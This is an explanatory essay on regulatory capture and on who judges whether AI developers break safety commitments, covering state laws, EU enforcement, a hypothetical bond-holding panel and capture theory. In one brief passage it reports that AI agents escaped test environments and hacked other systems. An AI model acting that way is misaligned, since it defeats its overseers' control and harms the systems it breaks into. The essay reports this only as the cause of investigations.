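# Regulatory capture and the bodies that judge AI safety commitments

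## Who decides whether an AI developer has broken a safety commitment

Regulatory capture occurs when a special interest, through its own efforts, steers a decision-maker away from its public purpose and towards serving that interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying the agencies that oversee industries such as railways and banking. It applies to AI because the companies that build the most capable systems have made public safety promises, and somebody has to judge when a company has broken one.

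Frontier developers, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Many publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company will test for and what it will do at given levels of danger. For instance, a framework might promise that the company will test each new model for its ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and hold back any model that scores above a set mark until certain protections are working. Such a promise takes effect at a difficult time, when the company has a finished model and competitors are close behind.

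A developer that breaks a safety commitment may face nothing worse than bad publicity. A bond adds a financial penalty. The developer puts up money in advance and loses it if it breaks the commitment, much as a builder may post a bond against failing to finish a job. Nobody has to chase the developer for payment, and everyone knows beforehand how much is at risk.

But even with a bond, someone still has to decide whether the developer has broken its commitment. The developer would have a conflict of interest in deciding this, and so would anyone who stood to receive the forfeited money. Without a bond, critics can allege a violation, the company can deny it, and the dispute can go unresolved indefinitely. Both arrangements need an adjudicator, meaning a person or body with the power to decide whether a developer has broken a safety commitment. A breach finding is the adjudicator's formal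 declaration that a developer has broken a commitment.

### Four steps to a breach finding

Suppose a developer with the biological-weapons promise above releases a model, and a former employee alleges that the model had scored above the promise's threshold. Somebody must first obtain the test results, the model itself, the internal messages about the release, and the dates when the protections took effect. Nearly all of this evidence is on the developer's computers.

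The next step is to interpret the commitment. Frameworks contain phrases such as "significant help" that reasonable people read differently, and a developer may argue that a trial with selected customers was not a release. Developers also revise their frameworks, so an adjudicator may have to settle which version applied on the day of the alleged breach. California's law requires a large developer to publish any material change within 30 days and give a short reason for it, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk.

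An official who privately thinks a company broke a safety commitment must still decide whether to declare a breach, and may prefer a quiet correction to a public finding. The final step is the penalty, which might be a fine, an order to withdraw the model or the loss of a bond. Whoever sets the amount of a fine can soften a harsh verdict. A bond of fixed size removes that discretion, so more of the pressure falls on the decision to declare a breach.

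One body can carry out all four steps, or several can share them. Either way, a developer faces a meaningful penalty only if every step goes against it. It escapes that penalty if evidence is missing, the commitment is read generously, officials stay silent or the fine is only a token.

### State officials

California was the first US state to turn safety frameworks into legal obligations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the required framework as a company-wide account of how the developer identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. Developers still write their own frameworks, but a large developer that fails to follow its framework now faces a civil penalty,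 scaled to severity and capped at $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Amendments had lowered the cap from $10 million, according to a second California Legislature analysis.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. The act exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to check whether officials overlooked something. The Attorney General enforces the act, and according to PolicyRisk, nobody else can sue for the penalties. If the Attorney General sues, a court gives the authoritative interpretation of the developer's framework, rules on whether there was a violation and sets the penalty. This gives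 the Attorney General a veto, because no court will impose a penalty unless that office sues, however strong the evidence.

New York's RAISE Act covers much the same ground as California's law but sets up enforcement differently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. As of December 2026, nobody is enforcing it yet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the content of the frameworks is identical in the two states. Unlike California, New York is creating a standing office within its Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports, oversee enforcement and make rules. Its rules can settle some disputes over meaning before any case arises, whereas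 California's Attorney General would have to argue them in court. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains that the office will enforce some provisions against large developers and that the state's Attorney General can also enforce certain obligations. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

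Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Private auditors will gather evidence and assess what it means. This will provide much more information than California's officials get from a developer's own summaries, but someone with legal power still has to act on the auditor's opinion before a developer is penalized.

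### The European Commission

In the European Union, the European Commission can take a case through all four steps by itself. It supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It judges developers against the EU's AI Act, so it can penalise a developer for departing from its own framework only if the developer has also violated the Act.

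The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The facts are already partly public, and much may depend on how the Act is interpreted. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

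### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Much of the expertise in testing frontier models lies outside government, with the developers and with organisations such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An outside evaluator can supply evidence and publish an opinion, but it has no power to rule that a developer has broken a commitment, and it sees only what the developer chooses to show. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, describes this access as discretionary, covered by a non-disclosure agreement and granted one release at a time. The piece, whose three contributors include two former chief AI officials at US agencies, also warns that the science of these tests is unsettled and that a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing.

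President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia endorsed outside assessment on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should run internal controls over its frontier models, have an internal team check those controls, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

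The accord names no enforcer and no penalty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms similarly. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, not whether the company kept its published promises, and reports to the company's own board.

The accord also does not settle who may do the auditing. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) objects that without rules on auditors' qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements. But *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, similarly concludes that the companies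 remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, sets out a more intrusive model. Government agencies would define levels of hazard, and independent examiners would be placed inside the companies, an arrangement modeled on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would see decisions as developers made them. According to the proposal, outside researchers now usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

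### The Hassabis proposal

Among the developers themselves, the plan that has advanced furthest began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he called for a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

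Under the proposal, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a great deal of computing power, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would mainly assess whether a model is safe to release. That would not always settle the related question of whether the developer has kept its promises, since a developer could skip a test it had pledged to run and still release a harmless model.

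The federal half of the plan has since failed. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

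A Chinese account of that report, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest list of the authority's intended functions. The authority would support third-party testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, so a body founded by the developers would interpret those commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department that already runs some. It had not settled membership either, although the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many makers of open-source models.

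Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. FINRA can fine and expel its members, so the comparison omits the powers that matter most for a breach finding. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, made a different complaint, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. That accusation concerns rules that shut out rivals, whereas a developer facing a breach finding would want lenience for itself. An authority run by its largest members could be accused of both excluding their rivals and treating those members leniently.

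### A panel with a billion-dollar bond

None of these bodies holds a bond that a developer could forfeit. California, New York and the European Union rely on fines after a violation, the accord carries no penalty, and the reports on the planned standards authority mention no bond. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that New York will charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, but they owe this fee whether or not they keep their commitments.

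No such institution exists, so this case is hypothetical. A developer deposits $1 billion with an independent custodian and agrees to lose it if a panel of five finds that it has broken its safety framework. The panel gathers the evidence, interprets the framework and votes. If three members vote that there was a breach, the custodian must take the whole sum, and the panel cannot reduce it. California could impose the same loss only by penalizing a thousand violations at the maximum amount. A European fine could be that large for a single case, but only if the company's turnover were about $33 billion or more.

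The panel can make two kinds of error. A false acquittal, in which the panel finds no breach although one occurred, returns the money to a developer that broke its commitment and may leave a dangerous model in use. A false breach finding takes $1 billion from a developer that kept its commitment and gives every other developer a reason to write vaguer commitments or refuse to post a bond.

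## What capture means and how to recognise it

A wrong verdict is weak evidence of capture, because a panel that nobody had tried to influence could make either error too. People who dislike a correct verdict may also suspect capture. Telling these situations apart requires a definition of capture and a standard of proof.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) count regulation as captured only if an industry meant to turn it from the public interest towards the industry's own, acted to do so, and succeeded consistently or repeatedly. Their definition covers both the writing and the enforcement of rules, and it also applies to other groups that can distort regulation, such as labour unions or activists.

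The phrase "consistently or repeatedly" suits an agency that makes thousands of decisions, but the panel with the billion-dollar bond might decide one case in ten years. A developer that steered that one decision would defeat the purpose of the bond without leaving a pattern. For a body like this, it makes more sense to count a single steered verdict as capture. Accusers would then have less evidence, because one verdict cannot show a trend.

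### What an accuser must prove

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to start with a "defeasible" account of the public interest, one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry acted to bring about this shift and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

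For most regulators, the public interest is hard to define. Some scholars define it by what voters and their representatives repeatedly choose, others by calculations of economic welfare, and Carpenter and Moss do not pick between them. The panel's standard is easier because the panel only has to decide correctly whether the developer broke its framework. A correct verdict serves that purpose even when the framework is weak.

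Intent is harder to establish. In an 1892 letter that scholars have often quoted, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that with age it would come to see things as the railroads did. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one interested observer's prediction. It does not show that the commission went on to favour the railroads, or that the railroads made it do so.

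Carpenter and Moss think the American case closest to full proof of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the companies they oversaw. But Carpenter and Moss say the evidence of what the airlines did, and why, is incomplete even in this case.

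Neither motive nor benefit is enough to show that a developer has captured the panel. Every developer with $1 billion at risk has a motive to influence the panel, including those that never try, and a company can benefit from a coincidence, a mistake or a sound decision. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high standard of evidence will miss some real capture, but they accept this because they believe observers currently diagnose capture far too often.

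### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, a special interest reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the special interest does so much damage that the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of the same book, write the boundary as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η (eta) the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

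B − K − C < η.

Suppose the panel prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $30 million to run, and that any net benefit above zero justifies keeping it. Capture that wastes $40 million of the benefit is weak, because the public still gains $30 million. Capture becomes strong once the loss passes $70 million. This test measures harm to the public, not how thoroughly the industry controls the regulator, so an industry could dominate a very valuable regulator and still leave the public with a net gain.

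A panel that always acquitted would count as strongly captured even if it cost almost nothing, because customers and legislators would be reassured by its verdicts and might relax their own scrutiny. Olney thought a commission that supervised the railroads in name only would benefit them in the same way.

Early scholars of capture worried mostly about companies that wanted more regulation, because rules can keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for the opposite case, in which companies make rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They suspect that this kind is now more common. One of their examples is a bank that chooses its markets or legal form to fall under the least demanding regulator. A false acquittal engineered by a developer would also be corrosive capture.

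The remedy for strong capture depends on its kind. Repealing regulation may help when an industry uses it to shut out competitors. But if an industry has severely weakened a safety regulator, repeal would remove what protection remains, and it may be better to replace the regulator. The US Interior Department replaced the Minerals Management Service, its offshore oil regulator, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

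### Bribery, error, deference and persuasion

Bribery is one means of capture. A developer that pays three judges to acquit has captured the panel if the judges would otherwise have found a breach. If they would have acquitted anyway, the payment is still a crime, but it did not change the verdict. Capture can also happen without a bribe. Moss and Carpenter judge that explicit purchase is the exception in the United States, and that unspoken exchanges, for example through campaign contributions, are more typical.

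An honest error is one the developer did not try to cause. A judge might misread a test score, or assume that a protection started working a week earlier than it did. The same mistake would point towards capture if the developer had written a misleading summary to cause it. A lack of resources can also look like capture from outside. A panel with two engineers may be unable to repeat a developer's tests and may miss a breach that a larger staff would have caught, so its record of acquittals would look just like a captured panel's. But the shortage could itself be a product of capture if developers had campaigned to keep the panel's budget small.

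Sometimes the pressure on a regulator comes from voters and politicians. Critics widely saw the Minerals Management Service as a captive of the oil industry. Moss and Carpenter summarise a study by Christopher Carrigan, which found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had pushed it in the same direction and given it aims that may have been incompatible. An AI adjudicator could be in a similar position if legislators told it both to enforce safety commitments and to keep the national industry ahead.

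Deference means giving weight to somebody else's judgement. A panel might accept a developer's reading of an ambiguous test because the developer's scientists designed the test. That can be sensible, and the panel's founders might require it. It becomes evidence of capture when the developer has worked to obtain more deference than the panel's purpose justifies. Fair persuasion is easier to classify. If a developer persuades three judges with a sound argument, the verdict has moved towards the right answer, whereas someone alleging capture has to show that it moved away from it.

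Reiss (2014) goes further and objects to calling close relations between industry and regulator "capture" at all. Reiss argues that the word presents the relationship as bad from the start and so obscures its possible benefits, which researchers in a separate literature on collaboration take seriously. The objection works against people who infer capture from closeness alone, but it is weaker against Carpenter and Moss, whose test would not count a close relationship as capture if it left decisions unharmed.

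### Three acquittals

Suppose the panel hears the former employee's allegation that a model passed the biological-weapons threshold before release. It acquits the developer, which keeps its $1 billion. The panel could have reached that verdict in very different ways.

In one version, the decisive evidence is confidential because the test records describe how to make a pathogen. The panel publishes only its conclusion that the score was below the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell what the correct verdict was, so they cannot show that the panel departed from it. The charge of capture is neither proven nor refuted, though a second reader with access to the records could settle it.

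Evaluators already face a version of this problem. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal models and non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the report. Readers could therefore rely on the conclusions being METR's own, but the companies could still withhold evidence readers would need to check them.

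In another version all the evidence is public, but the commitment is vague. The developer promised to hold back any model that gave novices "significant help", and the model gave them some help. Two careful judges could disagree about whether that was a breach, so clearing the developer on a reasonable reading doesn't show that the panel departed from its purpose. The developer may well have chosen the phrase to leave itself room, but it was writing its own promise, so there was no public decision-maker to capture at that stage. That would change if a public body had to approve the framework and the developer had pressed it to accept the vague wording. It would also be reasonable to suspect capture if the panel read one developer's vague phrases generously and another's strictly.

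In the last version, the developer was right. The employee had seen a preliminary score, and a corrected test put the model below the threshold. But the developer still courted the judges for months and hinted at future favours to influence their verdict. The verdict was correct and would have been the same without these efforts. This was attempted capture, and the panel's rules should punish it whether or not it succeeded, but the acquittal should stand.

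A one-line announcement would look the same in all three cases. Written reasons and a log of every contact between the judges and the developer would let outsiders tell most of these cases apart.

### How a neutral regulator can favour large companies

Even over a long series of verdicts, large developers could win more often than small ones without having captured the panel. Much of the economic literature would infer capture from such a pattern, following George Stigler, who argued that a regulation's true purpose should be deduced from its effects. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, uses a mathematical model to show that this inference can fail.

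The model describes a regulator deciding when to approve a product, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the main example. The regulator favours no company. It wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe, and it treats approval as irreversible because withdrawing a harmful drug would not repair the damage to that reputation. Patients press for quick approval. The regulator therefore updates its estimate of the drug's danger as trial results come in, and approves the drug once the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict while the regulator is very unsure, since waiting would bring useful information, and it loosens as the uncertainty shrinks.

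Carpenter then assumes that a product's danger has two parts, one specific to the product and one common to everything its maker produces. Each product that a company submits teaches the regulator something about the common part. After time t in review, the regulator's remaining uncertainty about a product is

S = 1 / [1/(s + v) + t/σ²],

where s is the variation in danger between products, v is the regulator's uncertainty about the company, and σ² is the noise in the trial results. In the model v equals 1 for an unknown company and falls to 1/10 for a company with nine approved products and none pending. If s is 1 and the review has run long enough for t/σ² to equal 1, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.67 for the newcomer and 0.52 for the familiar company. The familiar company faces a looser threshold, so it can expect quicker approval even if the two companies are equally safe.

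Because of this advantage, a familiar company with a somewhat worse-than-average safety record may win approval sooner than an unknown one whose product had identical trial results. In the model, the first company to offer a treatment for a disease also has an advantage. Once patients have one drug, they press less hard for another, so later entrants wait longer, sometimes even when their drugs are better. Large companies tend to submit more products and enter new markets earlier, so they gain both advantages without influencing anyone.

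Something similar could happen to an AI adjudicator. A panel that had examined twenty of Google's models would know how Google runs its tests and could close a new inquiry into Google sooner than one into a start-up. It might also hesitate to find a breach if doing so would take a widely used model away from hospitals and schools, which would favour the largest developers because they have the most users. The parallel depends on the panel's procedure, because Carpenter's regulator can wait until it is confident. If the panel had to decide by a fixed date and accusers had to prove a breach, uncertainty would tend to help the company the panel knew less well.

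The model's predictions differ from those of capture theory. If familiarity explains the advantage of large companies, that advantage should shrink or vanish when researchers compare companies with the same number of past submissions. A company's safety record should also affect its results. The head start of early entrants should depend on how well consumers are organised, whereas capture theory predicts that it depends on how well producers are organised. Researchers can test such predictions on thousands of drug applications. The panel would never hear enough cases for such tests, so observers would have to study how it reached each verdict.

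A historical case illustrates the same point. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and scholars commonly attribute this to the quiet influence of existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the episode and, according to Moss and Carpenter, found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

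### Rivals with a reason to want a breach

The competitors of a developer on trial can also gain from the verdict, since they would pick up some of its customers if a breach finding forced it to withdraw a model. A rival might therefore give the panel misleading test results, or pay for a campaign to press the judges. If that led to a false breach finding, the rival would have captured the panel, just as a developer would have by engineering a false acquittal.

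Economists have long suspected companies of using regulation against competitors. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a US workplace standard on cotton dust once they had met it, and he presumed that they valued the cost it would impose on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia or public support. The same caution applies when an AI company reports a competitor's breach. The company has an obvious interest in reporting it, but it may also be right, and it may be one of the few organisations able to spot the problem.

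*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with the other leading developers, suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Rivals would bring expertise that few outsiders have. But they would also have a reason to find fault, or to agree to go easy on each other, so it would be safer to treat their reports as evidence than as final judgments.

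### The complaint about effective altruism

Funders and advocates may care more about a cause than about money. In 2026, critics made this charge against the organisations that test frontier models. Many of those organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing the risks of advanced AI.

The complaint takes two forms, which predict opposite errors. One is that the evaluators are ideologues who exaggerate the danger, which would lead them to find breaches that didn't happen. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that prominent figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in mid-September. Critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went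 from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an article by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, described AI safety experts as a partisan class posing as neutral and named METR among them. Its evidence against METR included the chief executive's support for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

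The other form is that the evaluators are too close to the companies, which would lead them to clear companies wrongly. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives hold this view. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

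*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the most detailed case. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had called for evaluators inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities they fund, to evaluators, and describes staff moving between these organisations. Bak-Coleman suggests that if oil companies and their investors had built such a network to assess oil companies, few people would call the assessors independent.

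METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano had joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials also told Axios, which published Curi's article, that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judging what models can do. On its website, METR says that it is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. It also says that AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, which are units of model use that customers normally pay for, so its work depends partly on the companies' cooperation even without their money.

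The critics have documented relationships and possible motives, but they have not identified an assessment that was wrong because of either. There is also some evidence against capture. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report. METR found that a staff survey gave little information about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small. It also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. A captured evaluator would have had reason to keep these points private. Still, the review is limited evidence of how METR would behave as a judge, because a critical review harms Anthropic far less than a breach finding with $1 billion at stake.

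Bak-Coleman's main argument is about public trust, so it does not depend on an assessment having been corrupted. It borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, namely whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the result. An evaluator could fail that test without having been captured. Loss of trust is a good enough reason to keep somebody off the panel, since another candidate can take the seat, but declaring that a panel's verdict was the product of capture should require fuller proof.

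### Governments with leverage over a developer

Elected governments are entitled to influence regulators. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees measurably changed enforcement at the US mine-safety agency, beyond any influence from the mining industry. Voters may want such changes. But a government is acting as a special interest when it wants a particular verdict on a safety commitment for reasons unconnected with that commitment.

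The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a state can put on a developer. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. This account comes from Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

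The courts have disagreed over it. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider the continued use of Claude a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

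The designation is an example of leverage over a developer rather than capture of an adjudicator, because the Pentagon made the decision itself, as a customer in a dispute with its supplier. But a government with that much at stake might also put pressure on a panel, and it could want either verdict. If a developer had refused the government's terms, a breach finding would add to the pressure on the developer. If a developer had given way and dropped a limit that its safety framework promised to keep, both the government and the developer would want a finding of no breach. The second case is more dangerous because the two most powerful parties would be on the same side.

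Governments can also influence the bodies that do the testing. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently gained an informal reporting line from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. Officials there had been asked to report to a White House office. This does not show that any test result changed, but informal reporting makes it harder for outsiders to tell ordinary supervision from pressure over a particular company.

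### Capture as an all-purpose accusation

With so many possible captors, a losing party will always find somebody to blame. A developer that forfeits its bond can say rivals or effective altruists controlled the panel. If the panel acquits, the developer's critics can say the developer controlled it. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea". The underlying problem, according to the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, is that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some, along with organisations that represent them.

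Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, tested whether people use the word in this self-serving way. Yackee asked interest groups that had taken part in work on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents whether industry had captured the process. Groups involved in the same decision answered differently, even though Yackee gave them all the same definition. Groups that had not got what they wanted were more likely to say yes.

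Yackee's result shows that an accusation of capture from a losing party is weak evidence, because losing parties tend to make it anyway. It does not show that the accusations were false. If an industry had captured a decision, the groups that lost would have good reason to say so, and the same pattern would appear in the data.

Regulated companies can also benefit from accusations of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that casual claims of capture often come with demands to abolish the regulation, which some regulated companies want. A developer facing a strict panel could call it captured in the hope of replacing it with a lenient one. The panel can best protect itself by deciding, before any case arises, which facts would amount to a breach. Accusers would then have to show where the verdict departed from that standard and who was responsible.

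## Why a developer would seek a favourable verdict, and who would supply it

A developer's stake in a case is the money, or its equivalent, that it would gain or lose by the verdict. Suppose a developer with a $1 billion bond is awaiting the panel's decision, and its lawyers put the chance of forfeiture at 60%. If some effort by the company, honest or not, would cut that chance to 20%, it would be worth spending anything less than $400 million (40% of $1 billion) on that effort.

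The bond may be the smaller part of what the developer stands to lose, because customers and investors would also react to a breach finding. Suppose the developer is worth $1.75 trillion, a realistic figure for a leading AI company in late 2026, and a breach finding would take 1% off that value. The developer would then lose $17.5 billion on top of the bond, so cutting the chance of a breach finding from 60% to 20% is worth $7.4 billion to it. A smaller bond would barely reduce the temptation, since halving it to $500 million would lower that figure only to $7.2 billion.

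Suppose the same change in the odds costs the public the same amount, $7.4 billion, because a dangerous model is more likely to stay in use. Spread over 100 million people, that is $74 each. Hardly anyone would spend a weekend reading test reports over $74, and anyone who did would have almost no effect on the verdict.

### Stigler's argument

The best-known economic theory of regulation rests on this kind of imbalance. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Before then, economists had tended to assume that governments regulate to correct market failures.

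The theory starts from the state's power to coerce. A government can take people's money and forbid them to trade, and no company can lawfully do either. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from this power: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitutes for its product or promote goods that go with it, and fixed prices. Industries often prefer barriers over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. The panel can take $1 billion from one company. An acquittal would let that company keep the money, much like a subsidy that newcomers cannot share.

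The next premise, that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones, comes from the economist Mancur Olson. His *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why people often fail to act on an interest they all share. Each member of a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Stigler added that voters choose rarely, and between bundles of policies. They cannot vote on oil quotas alone, and learning about every such policy would take more time than it was worth. A developer on trial does not have to organise a group, because it alone pays for its defence and keeps the bond.

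Stigler assumed that politicians grant favours to organised groups in return for the votes and resources their parties need. An industry can rally votes, contribute to campaigns, help with fundraising and provide jobs for party workers. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten may work to elect a replacement, while the voters who benefited from the refusals have barely noticed them.

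### Truck weights and barbers' licences

Stigler tested the theory on American state laws. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take business from the railways. If organised interests had shaped the limits, they should have been looser where many farmers owned trucks, and tighter where railways carried goods over short distances, because trucks competed best on short routes. Stigler also expected looser limits in states with good roads, which heavy trucks would damage less. Stigler estimated the equation

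weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (length of rail haul) + d × (share of good roads)

for 48 states in the case of four-wheel trucks and 46 in the case of six-wheel trucks.

Every estimate had the expected sign. For each extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul, the weight limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and about 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. The three factors together accounted for half of the variation in the four-wheel limits and a quarter of the variation in the six-wheel limits. Stigler described all three as statistically significant, but the six-wheel estimate for roads was only 1.15 times its standard error, well below the usual threshold of about two. Railway influence was plainest in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or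 more and so competed with the trains between them.

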